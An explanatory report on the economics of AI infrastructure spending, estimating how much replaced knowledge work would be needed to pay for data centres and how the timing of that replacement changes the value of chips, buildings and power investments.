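# When AI Replaces Human Work, and What the Date Means for Investment in AI Infrastructure

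## What is being built, and what it means for AI to replace work

AI infrastructure is the chips, servers, data-centre buildings and power supply that companies use to train and run AI models. A few very large technology companies now spend several hundred billion dollars a year on it, and they have told investors to expect higher spending next year. Some of the return will come from products they already sell, such as advertising, web search and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). Much of the rest depends on AI doing work that firms now pay people to do. The timing matters because the chips, which account for a large share of the spending, lose their value within a few years.

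### Who is buying, and how much

The four largest buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Analysts usually call these four, Oracle and sometimes a few others hyperscalers because they run cloud computing at the largest scale. Meta is an exception, since it has no large cloud business and builds mainly for its own products.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets. The four companies' combined capex was $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth annual count by the cloud-spending blog Platformonomics. At the end of October, the companies' guidance to investors for 2026 totaled $720-740 billion, according to the blog's quarterly tally, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

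| Capex, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, guidance in January | 2026, guidance in late October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 92 | 175-185 | 195-205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 115-135 | 135-145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 140+ (estimate) | 170 |
| Four together | 251 | 416 | 640+ | 720-740 |

The 2024 figures for individual companies are calculated from the growth rates Platformonomics gives and include some rounding. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2024.

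Other counts differ. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figures of $359 billion for the same four companies in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier. Much of the gap for 2025 probably comes from finance leases, under which a company pays for equipment over its working life much as if it had bought it on credit. Platformonomics includes these leases, and Microsoft alone took on $29 billion of them that year. Because companies define capex differently on their earnings calls, the research group Epoch AI built its own series from regulatory filings. With Oracle included, capex in that series grew about 72 percent a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025.

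The companies do not publish how much of this goes to AI, so nobody outside them knows exactly. Amazon's 2025 total includes almost $40 billion for its retail business, and Google's data centres also serve Search and YouTube. Epoch AI thinks that what the companies tell investors broadly supports the claim that AI is driving the growth.

The companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon, for example, has said only "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a trillion dollars that year. The market research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, adding Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. On 14 October it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce has raised its 2026 forecast during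 the year. In May, in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), it expected $830 billion.

Part of the increase buys no additional computing. TrendForce links it to more expensive servers, component shortages and the advance payments some suppliers now want. In August it estimated, in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), that memory chips alone would take 47 percent of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. The 2027 share is hard to believe, since 68 percent of $1.5 trillion is about as much as TrendForce expects the whole world to spend on servers that year. Still, if prices are rising this fast, doubling capex adds much less capacity than it would at stable prices.

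Google told investors that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent on data centres. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analysis, describes the equipment. The basic unit is the accelerator, a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia, the leading maker, packs 72 of them into a single rack, and a large site holds hundreds of thousands, with liquid cooling and often its own power supply. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that chips, buildings and power will cost about $7.6 trillion in total from 2026 to 2031. They start from the chip sales that Wall Street expects of Nvidia and add the buildings and electricity those chips would need, so the figure describes the scale of current plans and does not predict customer demand.

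Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also disclosed more than $3 trillion of future contractual commitments between them, well beyond a single year's capex, according to *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Alphabet's part exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Meta's exceeds $800 billion, and a little under half of that is rent on data centres whose leases have not yet begun, payable over up to 30 years. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders, the cash they have left after capex, at $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

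### Training a model and running it

Before a model can be sold, a developer trains it by adjusting its internal numbers on very large amounts of data until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer customers' questions or carry out their tasks is called inference. AI can replace human work only through inference, because training a model does no work for anyone.

AI developers use computing for more than training the models they release. Before the final training run, they also run experiments at various sizes, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

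Lee and Greenbaum argue that the balance between training and running models (inference) has little effect on how much infrastructure companies must build in total, but that a faster shift towards inference brings revenue sooner, because the same chips then serve paying customers. Cloud companies also earn some revenue from training by renting chips to developers. In March 2026 S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply, and that inference should eventually bring in more revenue than training. It also reported that market analysts could not yet link AI investment to appreciable returns.

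### What counts as replacing work

The work in question is mostly knowledge work, meaning paid work that consists mainly of handling information and that a person could largely do at a computer. Replacement, or displacement, means that AI does work people were paid to do, so a firm needs fewer paid hours for the same output. The term covers several different things, and estimates of when replacement will happen often go wrong because they don't distinguish between them.

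A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a contract clause or reconciling an account. A job is a set of tasks that a firm hires one person to do, along with responsibility for the result. Studies of AI's reach usually count tasks. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of the main positions on AI and work, cites a study by researchers at OpenAI, Wharton and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The study found that GPT-4, together with software that companies were likely to build around it, could speed up more than half of the tasks of more than 46 percent of workers. This finding concerns faster tasks, not jobs at risk, and Tawil treats studies of this type as giving an upper bound on what AI could automate.

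How many jobs AI replaces depends on how the remaining work can be divided among people. Suppose AI can do 60% of an accountant's tasks. A firm with one accountant still needs that accountant for the other 40%. A firm with ten could in principle combine the remaining work into four jobs, but someone would have to reorganize it, and client relationships or legal sign-off may be hard to reassign.

AI helps workers when they produce more in the same hours, and replaces work when the firm uses the gain to cut paid hours. The same software can do either, depending on what the firm does with the time saved. Tawil describes a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble in which single employees with AI matched the performance of whole teams without it on real product-development problems. The company would be replacing work if it then gave each problem to one person and shrank the department, whereas AI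 would be helping its employees if it kept everyone and took on more problems.

Which of these happens depends a lot on demand for the product. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four automatic checkouts and one employee to watch them. Output per worker rises, but employment falls because a cheaper checkout does not lead shoppers to buy more groceries. If lower costs bring in many new customers, a firm may keep or add staff. Economists who expect AI to create more work than it removes put considerable weight on this effect.

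A seller of AI can earn money whether its customers use AI to assist workers or to replace them. A firm that keeps its payroll and adds AI has to pay for it by selling extra output, while a firm that cuts hours can pay for it with the wages it saves. Revenue figures do not show which has happened, because a subscription that helps a programmer looks the same in the seller's accounts as one that replaces a programmer.

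A firm can cut hours without layoffs by leaving posts empty when people quit or by recruiting fewer juniors. Tawil expects that firms in fields such as law, where top professionals often bill more than $1,000 an hour, could hire significantly fewer junior staff each year even if senior staff stay. He cites a 2025 Stanford preprint that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no matching change among older workers. Other researchers dispute how much AI has affected the labour market so far.

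The way a firm cuts staff also determines how quickly its workforce shrinks. Layoffs could halve it in a month. If the firm instead waits for people to leave, and one in ten employees does so each year without being replaced, halving the workforce will take between six and seven years, however good the software is.

### From a capable model to a paid-for data centre

Between the spending and its return lies a chain of events, each of which has to happen before the next can:

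1. A model becomes able to do a task to the standard a buyer needs, at a lower cost than a person.
2. A firm adopts it and changes how it works.
3. The firm needs fewer paid hours.
4. The firm pays part of what it saves to the AI seller. That part is the capture share.
5. The seller's revenue pays for the data centre, either directly, if the seller owns it, or through the rent it pays to a cloud company.

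Researchers who expect slow change argue that reliability matters as well as raw ability. As Tawil explains their argument, people may still have to check all the work of a model that is right 99 percent of the time, which reduces the hours saved. These researchers also cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to become reliable. Adoption is slow too, because firms have to redesign procedures and organisations around the new tool. Those who expect fast change reply that AI is so much cheaper than professional staff that employers have an enormous incentive to overcome these obstacles, and that competition from AI-first firms will force hesitant ones to adopt AI.

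The capture share is the fraction of the wage saving from AI that goes to its sellers. If AI saves a firm $100,000 in wages and the firm pays $20,000 for it, the capture share is 20 percent. Competition among sellers tends to lower that share, so AI can replace work without much money reaching the companies that built the data centres.

The last link already involves large sums. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion, about 55% of it, on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, puts its future computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 25 times its annualized first-half revenue.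 Revenue has been growing very fast, although Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter. The cloud companies that count on those commitments therefore depend on Anthropic gaining customers it does not yet have.

Because each link takes time, the question of when AI will replace work has several answers. Tawil quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who believes AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also quotes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect transformative economic effects to take decades. They disagree, but they are also predicting different events, since Amodei is talking about entry-level jobs and Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about the economy and society as a whole. An engineer might give a third date, the year a model first passes a demanding test, and a bank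 lending against a data centre would care mainly about the year the revenue arrives.

In this report, the arrival date is the year in which AI in commercial use does a stated large share of knowledge work more cheaply than people. Any estimate of that date has to include the share, because the dates for a tenth of knowledge work and for half of it may be many years apart.

The companies have to commit before they know when AI will replace human work. Meta will start paying rent on its new data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Amazon's management told analysts in October that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity does not allow it. Amazon may be right, but most of the chips it is buying now will be obsolete well within ten years, and spending that can be sound if replacement comes in about two years can be ruinous if it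 comes in about ten.

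## How much replaced work would pay for the data centres

Whether a buyer can afford to wait two years or ten depends on how much money a data centre must bring in each year. A short calculation gives that amount, and a second converts it into a number of jobs.

### The break-even condition

A data centre breaks even when its yearly revenue equals:

> (purchase cost ÷ useful life) + running costs + (cost of capital × money still invested)

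The first term spreads the price of the equipment over its useful life. A server rack that costs $5 million and has a useful life of five years has to earn back $1 million a year. Useful life means the years in which the rack earns enough to be worth running, and it can end well before the rack breaks. Running costs are mainly electricity and maintenance. The cost of capital is the yearly percentage return that shareholders and lenders expect on their money. A company that pays from its own cash bears this cost too, since it could have invested the cash elsewhere. The charge applies only to money the company has not yet earned back, so it falls over time.

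### What a one-gigawatt campus has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power, roughly the electricity use of 850,000 American homes, costs about $41 billion. He starts with a 200-megawatt site holding about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips. The site costs $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power supply. Five such sites draw a gigawatt and cost $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power.

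The equipment has a much shorter useful life than the buildings and power infrastructure. Technology firms generally expect AI chips to earn revenue for five to six years, according to the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, though others dispute that figure. The table below uses five years for the equipment, a round 20 years for buildings and power, and a 10 percent cost of capital.

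The calculation takes its running costs from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), which estimates about $0.2 million a year per rack for electricity, maintenance, networking and other items. Staff add little to this, because a 200-megawatt site employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running, according to typical estimates cited in Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026).

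| $ billion | Purchase cost | Cost ÷ useful life | Cost of capital, average year | Needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment (5 years) | 28 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Buildings and power (20 years) | 13 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Running costs | | | | 1.2 |
| Whole campus | 41 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 9.8 |

So the campus has to earn almost a quarter of its purchase price every year, and the computing equipment accounts for three-quarters of that. (A lender who wanted equal annual payments would ask for slightly more, about $10.1 billion a year.) The amount depends much more on how long the chips last than on the cost of capital. The campus needs $13.7 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $8.8 billion if it lasts six. Raising the cost of capital from 10 to 15 percent adds only about $1.2 billion.

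Nearly all of this cost is fixed, so the owner owes it whether or not anyone uses the machines. Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) accordingly says that a payback calculation depends on the machines' useful life, their utilisation (the share of time they are busy) and customers' willingness to pay.

At present, the owners of such machines seem to earn far more than the revenue they need. Carpinelli and colleagues found that major cloud providers quoted $6.6-10.1 million a year to rent a comparable rack, and they put the payback period of a fully used data centre at about one year. The campus needs about $1.7 million a year per rack, so at the lowest quoted price its racks could stand idle three-quarters of the time. The quoted prices are list prices in a market short of capacity, and large customers presumably pay less because they negotiate their own contracts.

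High rents also do not show that the final customers are paying enough, because many of the racks go to AI developers, who have to recover the rent from their own customers or from investors. Anthropic spent about 55 percent of its first-half revenue on computing and infrastructure, leaving the rest for salaries, sales and other costs. If that ratio held for all developers, a campus that needed $9.8 billion in rent would require about $18 billion in AI sales.

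### Turning revenue into jobs

If the revenue comes from replaced work, the number of jobs follows from what a seller earns on each:

> jobs replaced = revenue needed ÷ (annual pay × capture share)

If each replaced job saves $100,000 and sellers keep 20 percent of the saving, the one-gigawatt campus would need about 900,000 replaced jobs to support its $18 billion of sales. If sellers kept the whole saving, it would need about 180,000.

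Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, applies the same reasoning to the whole industry. He estimates that justifying today's spending would take $2.5 trillion a year in revenue. Blake (2026), in *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs*, reports that Ivezic used a salary of $100,000 a job. At that salary, AI would have to replace 25 million jobs if AI companies keep all of the saving, or 250 million if they keep a tenth. The table shows how the number changes with pay and with the share AI companies keep.

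| Jobs replaced for $2.5 trillion a year, millions | Pay $50,000 | Pay $100,000 | Pay $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers keep 100 percent | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 20 percent | 250 | 125 | 83 |
| 10 percent | 500 | 250 | 167 |

The capture share is the least certain of these inputs. A customer has little reason to switch unless it keeps part of the saving, so the top row gives a minimum number of jobs, and price competition among sellers could push the share much lower. In the campus example, cutting the chips' useful life from five years to three raises the revenue needed, and so the number of jobs, by 40 percent.

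The totals are the number of jobs that AI must be doing at any one time. They do not mean 25 million new redundancies every year, because customers keep paying for the software after they replace a post. The totals are also full-time equivalents, so AI could reach 25 million by doing a fifth of the work of 125 million people, few of whom might lose their jobs outright.

Ivezic compares his higher figure with the 159 million jobs on US payrolls. That makes the task look harder than it is, because AI companies sell worldwide. But most jobs outside rich countries pay far less than $100,000, so more of them would have to be replaced.

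His $2.5 trillion looks plausible for the next several years. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. At $9.8 billion a gigawatt, the computing alone would require about $1.8 trillion a year. If developers kept spending 55 percent of their revenue on computing, they would need about $3.3 trillion a year in AI sales to cover that. Blake, discussing Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, gives a similar figure of roughly $3.7 trillion a year by 2032.

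### Why other estimates differ

Published estimates of the revenue needed to pay for the data centres range from about $400 billion to about $6 trillion a year. Most of the difference comes from how much spending each estimate includes and which costs the revenue has to cover.

In *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025), the consulting firm Bain judged that a cloud company can sustain capex of about a quarter of its revenue, so $500 billion of capex a year requires $2 trillion of annual revenue. Bain expected the industry to need that much revenue by 2030 and to fall $800 billion a year short, even after counting the savings from AI.

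A year later, Bain raised the figure to about $6 trillion a year by 2031 (Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*). It kept the same ratio but now expected capex of up to $1.5 trillion a year.

Bain's ratio, which sets required revenue at four times annual capex, is more demanding than the break-even condition. The one-gigawatt campus needs about $6.3 billion of replacement spending a year and breaks even at $9.8 billion of annual revenue, or about 1.6 times as much. Part of the gap is reasonable, since a cloud company's revenue also pays for engineers, research, sales staff and profit. But a fast-growing industry spends far more than it needs for replacement, so a fixed multiple of one year's capex may overstate the revenue it needs that year.

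JPMorgan's figure is much lower. In *How is AI being monetized?*, published by the bank's asset-management arm, Aliaga (2026) estimates that a 10 percent return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. The investments total more than $5 trillion over five years, and $650 billion is 13 percent of that. At that rate, investors would need about 15 years to recover their money and earn 10 percent on it, even with no running costs, but the chips last only five or six years. At the campus's ratio of revenue to cost, $5 trillion of assets would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue a year.

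In June, Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan expected hyperscaler capex to exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027 and still described profitability as intact, although investors disagreed about how long returns would take to catch up with the spending.

Bernstein and Cummings come closest to calculating the break-even condition. They estimate that six companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion. They then work out the future revenue that would repay this investment, discounting later revenue because money received later is worth less. The companies would need $2.4 trillion over the next six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. If the forecasts of spending to 2030 hold, they would need $13.1-18.7 trillion over ten years. Bernstein and Cummings think growth on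 this scale is implausible and that AI is in a financial bubble.

Another economist, Baker (2026), estimates in *The AI Economics Don't Add Up* that AI companies need at least $1 trillion a year in revenue to break even, and more likely $1.5 trillion. He doubts they can earn that much, because most users could make do with cheap models.

| Estimate | Revenue needed per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
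| Aliaga (JPMorgan) | $650 billion | 10 percent return on more than $5 trillion, with slow payback |
| Bernstein and Cummings, past spending | $400-630 billion for six years | $1.2 trillion already spent by six companies |
| Bernstein and Cummings, with plans to 2030 | $1.3-1.9 trillion for ten years | A further $5.7 trillion of spending |
| Baker | $1-1.5 trillion | The AI companies' yearly costs |
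| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion by 2030 | Four times capex of $500 billion |
| Ivezic | $2.5 trillion | Today's spending |
| Bain, 2026, from Dina | About $6 trillion by 2031 | Four times capex of $1.5 trillion |

The yearly figures for Bernstein and Cummings are simple averages of their totals. Their low first figure covers only money already spent, so it is the revenue needed to avoid a loss on existing data centres. The higher estimates mostly assume that building continues, and companies could reduce the revenue required by building less.

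### Whether the money has to come from wages

The headline of *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) goes further than Ivezic's arithmetic by presenting the replacement of 250 million jobs as the only way to close the gap. That is too strong, because the 250 million figure depends on a capture share of a tenth and AI companies have other sources of revenue.

Subscriptions are the most obvious source of revenue, but consumers alone could not cover the whole sum. At $20 a month, raising $2.5 trillion a year would take more than ten billion subscribers, which is more than the world's population. In a similar calculation in 2025, the bond manager PIMCO estimated that $200 billion of servers could serve about 4.9 billion monthly users, who would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year at $20 a month each. Since 4.9 billion is over half the world's population, PIMCO thought the industry might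 instead be counting on software agents and business packages for much of the demand.

AI can earn money through advertising without customers paying for it directly. Much of Meta's return, for example, would come from higher advertising sales that nobody records as AI revenue. Dina reports Bain's estimate that chatbots with advertisements could add $100-200 billion or more a year by 2031 if they take over much of web search.

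Firms also pay for AI that helps the workers they already have. If AI adds 10 percent to the output of a programmer who earns $100,000, the extra work is worth about $10,000, and a seller that captures 20 percent of that value gets $2,000. The seller would have to help ten such programmers to earn as much as it would from replacing one. At the same pay and capture share, sellers would have to help 1.25 billion workers to raise $2.5 trillion, or replace 125 million jobs.

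The jobs formula therefore measures how much valuable work AI has to do, whether employers use it to cut hours or to produce more. If they produce more, nobody has to lose a job, but they need buyers for the extra output. AI revenue from these employers weakens the claim that mass layoffs are necessary, but it doesn't make the industry's target much easier to reach.

Bain's breakdown for 2031 is the most detailed estimate of where the money could come from. Existing kinds of product would bring in at most $1.8 trillion, including $1-1.4 trillion from businesses using AI in software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT. At $100,000 a job and a 20 percent capture share, that business revenue would correspond to the work of 50-70 million people. Dina adds to this the advertising revenue, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and industrial automation, and $900 billion from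 robots and simulations.

Some of these alternatives also replace workers, though not knowledge workers. Self-driving lorries replace drivers, and the $900 billion is based on a 10 percent cut in research and manufacturing costs. Even at the top of Bain's ranges, the named sources add up to about $3.3 trillion. The remaining $2.7 trillion or so would have to come from products that do not yet exist, and Bain's examples include AI-driven drug discovery and new battery materials.

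Bain draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Collins. Its own article, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), argues that AI must do more than raise productivity to justify the investment. PIMCO calculated that if labour savings were the only benefit, paying the industry $1.2 trillion a year would require labour's share of US national income to fall by four percentage points. That share fell by five points between 2000 and 2010, when American manufacturers moved much of their production abroad. Much like Bain, PIMCO concluded that investors must also be counting on new products.

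That is a reason to doubt that replacement alone will pay for everything companies plan to build. But it is not evidence that the new products will arrive, and neither firm offers much. The size of the market for work people now do for pay is already known, while any revenue figure for an undiscovered battery material is a guess.

### How much of today's revenue comes from replaced work

Nobody appears to have measured this. The sellers' accounts cannot separate AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one, and the larger cloud companies do not report their AI revenue separately. Carpinelli and colleagues looked for data on a simpler split, between computing sold to final users, such as households and governments, and computing that other businesses use to make their own products. They found none, and assumed that a large share went to final users, since few firms outside the AI industry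 had yet adopted the technology widely.

Estimates by Bernstein and Cummings give a rough ceiling on how many people's work AI is replacing. They calculate that the six companies need $520-850 billion of AI revenue next year, about three to four and a half times this year's figure, which implies roughly $180 billion this year. If all of this year's revenue came from replacing jobs that pay $100,000, AI would be doing the work of about 1.8 million people with suppliers receiving the full salary, or nine million with suppliers receiving 20 percent of it. The actual number must be smaller in either case, because some of the revenue comes from people using AI for themselves, from firms whose staff work with it, and from AI developers that pay their cloud bills with investors' money.

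## Why replacement in two years and in ten years are different investments

The break-even calculation assumes that a campus earns about the same amount every year. But if AI takes time to replace paid work, a campus will earn little at first and much more later. Investors use discounting to judge whether the later money is worth the wait.

### How discounting works

An investor who can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere turns $100 into $110 after one year and $121 after two. To that investor, a payment of $121 due in two years is worth $100 today. In general:

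> value today = payment ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years of waiting)

The discount rate is usually the cost of capital, which was 10 percent in the break-even calculation. At that rate, $18 billion is worth about $13.5 billion today if it arrives in three years and $6.3 billion if it arrives in eleven.

Net present value (NPV) is the sum of a project's future cash flows, each discounted in this way, minus the project's cost. A positive NPV means the project beats the investor's alternatives. A project can return more cash than it cost and still have a negative NPV if the cash comes late enough.

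### The same campus with a short wait and a long one

This example uses invented cash flows. Arrival means the date when AI does a fifth of knowledge work more cheaply than people, and that share is also an assumption. The $41 billion campus earns $6 billion a year after running costs until arrival, and $18 billion a year from then on. The chips last five years, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the buyer pays the whole price on the day the campus opens.

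If arrival takes two years, the campus has two lean years and three good ones:

| Year | Cash flow, $ billion | Worth today, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 18 | 11.2 |
| Total | 66 | 47.4 |

The total is $47.4 billion (the yearly figures are rounded), so the NPV is about $6 billion. One more lean year would lower the NPV to -$3 billion, although the campus would still take in $54 billion in cash.

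The chips wear out after five years, but the buildings and power supply, which cost $13 billion, last 20 years. If their value falls in proportion to their remaining life, they are still worth three-quarters of their price after five years, which adds about $6 billion in today's money to every case.

| Arrival after | NPV over the chips' life, $ billion | With surviving buildings and power, $ billion |
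|---|---|---|
| 2 years | +6 | +12 |
| 3 years | -3 | +3 |
| 4 years | -11 | -5 |
| 10 years | -18 | -12 |

If replacement is five or more years away, these chips earn $6 billion a year until they wear out and lose $18 billion overall, however long the wait.

Now suppose arrival is ten years off and the buyer can choose when to start. If the same campus opens in year eight, arrival is only two years away, and the campus is worth $6 billion on opening day. Discounted over eight years, that is about $3 billion today, compared with a loss of $18 billion from starting now. Opening in year ten would be better still, at about $10.5 billion.

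A buyer who starts now could instead keep the campus and replace the chips every five years. The first set wears out in year five and the second in year ten, when replacement arrives. Each of these sets costs $28 billion and earns less than $23 billion, valued as of the day of purchase, so it would lose money even if the building were free. The third set also costs $28 billion but earns $68 billion. Over the full fifteen years, the early buyer still loses about $5 billion in today's money, even after counting the remaining value of the buildings. A newcomer that opens in year ten avoids the losses on the first two sets and makes about $13 billion on the same basis.

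Even when arrival is two years off, it would be best to open the campus on the day of arrival, which would raise the NPV from $6 billion to more than $22 billion. Companies buy earlier because a campus takes years to build and nobody knows the arrival date. Real earnings would also climb gradually, so a one-year delay would change the result less than the table implies.

### What to buy for each wait

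Chips are the purchase most affected by when AI replaces human work. Lee and Greenbaum put a chip's life at four to six years, so if replacement is two years away, at least half of a new chip's life comes after it. If replacement is ten years away, a chip bought today will reach the end of its life before then, and it has to pay for itself from the customers AI already has.

The rest of the campus lasts longer. Arpu, a newsletter, puts the life of the building's shell and grid connection at about 20 years, and that of the cooling, electrical distribution and backup generators at 10 to 15. These parts could still be standing if replacement comes late, but they may not suit the chips in use by then. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5-10 kilowatts, whereas an AI rack now draws well above 100 and often needs liquid cooling, which many existing buildings cannot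 provide without extensive refitting. Lee and Greenbaum report that even data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next chips.

The $6 billion credit in the example is therefore generous. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, power supply accounts for only about $2 billion of the $13 billion. If the next chips needed a new building and only the power supply kept its value, the credit would fall below $1 billion.

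Power is the most durable purchase. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that power infrastructure lasts 25 years or more, and a plant connected to the grid can sell electricity to other customers if demand from AI falls short. But in many regions a grid connection takes five to seven years, according to Brightman's article for the investment firm Research Affiliates, *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026). A company that applies today would be connected too late if AI replaces human work in two years, but in good time if that happens in ten.

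Chip factories have a similar timetable. A new one takes several years to build and equip, then makes several generations of chips, although it needs new machinery along the way. Because an advanced factory can also make processors for phones and laptops, its owner depends less on when AI replaces human work than a data centre's owner does, but still needs enough orders until then.

Trained models have the shortest lives of all. Better rivals make a model obsolete even though it still works as well as it did at release. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how fast this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 percent in a year. Newer models from rival companies take about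 four-fifths of the lost share.

These figures overstate the loss in dollars because the marketplace grew so fast that models still on sale after a year earned about as much as before. Its customers are also unusually willing to switch, and large firms that have built a model into their own systems probably switch more slowly. Still, a developer can't train a model now and save it for when AI replaces human work, even if that is two years away. It can carry forward its know-how, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that know-how loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value each year. At that rate, a quarter to just over a third would remain after two years and less than 1 percent after ten.

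| Purchase | Approximate life | Arrival in about two years | Arrival in about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | About a year; know-how longer | Worth training partly for the know-how | Each model has to pay from early sales |
| Chips and servers | 4-6 years | Buy now | Buy only for existing demand |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 10-15 years | Buy with the chips | Wait, since later chips may need other designs |
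| Buildings | 20 years | Buy now | Wait, or design for refitting |
| Grid connections and power plants | 20-25 years or more | New ones mostly come too late | Sensible to start early |
| Chip factories | Several chip generations | New ones come too late for the start | Ready in time, but need other orders first |

A company that expects replacement to take ten years would secure land and power now and buy the chips later. At present, most of the money goes to computing equipment, which is about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. That spending makes sense for a company that expects replacement soon, or one that thinks today's customers alone will pay for the chips.

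### How long a chip earns its keep

All of this depends on the chips lasting about five years, which investors dispute. The public argument is mostly about depreciation, the yearly charge in a company's accounts that corresponds to the first term of the break-even condition. Rajgopal explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that if a company doubles the life it assumes for a chip, the charge halves and profit rises, although nothing real has changed.

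The big cloud companies now write off servers over five or six years, up from three or four, according to Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. In early 2025 Amazon cut the period for some equipment from six years back to five, citing the pace of AI development, and took about $920 million of charges on equipment it was retiring early. In the same reporting season Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers to five and a half years.

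Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, estimates that the large companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He calls the practice a common fraud. Cooper disagrees, because a company that plans to sell its chips after three years and one that plans to keep them for six can honestly assume different useful lives. A company that overestimates the life of its chips also has to show investors a loss later. Cooper worries more about American accounting rules, which do not require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. As a result, reported depreciation on AI infrastructure may be too low in the early years even if every estimate is honest.

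Depreciation affects cash flow only through taxes, so changing the accounting life does not otherwise alter the NPV of a campus. NPV does depend on the economic life, or how long the chips earn revenue. In the example with arrival after two years, the $6 billion gain becomes a $17 billion loss if the chips earn revenue for only three years, before any credit for buildings. If they earn revenue for six years, the gain rises to $17 billion.

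Brightman estimates the economic life of an AI chip at about three years, based on hourly rents for the H100, a leading Nvidia chip launched in 2022. Those rents fell from nearly $8 in 2024 to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 on the spot market in early 2026. He estimates that an H100 earns well for three years. In the fourth, its rent still covers its running costs, so the owner leaves it on, but no longer covers depreciation and the cost of capital too.

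He then works out how much of the four largest companies' capex, which he puts at $650 billion for 2026, adds to their equipment after they replace what has become obsolete. The net addition is $125 billion if chips last two years, about $215 billion if they last three, and roughly half of the $650 billion if they last five. In the two shorter cases, most of the spending only replaces obsolete equipment.

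Brightman argues that firms may need much longer than three years to reorganize around AI, so the chips' best years could pass before customers gain enough to pay for them in full.

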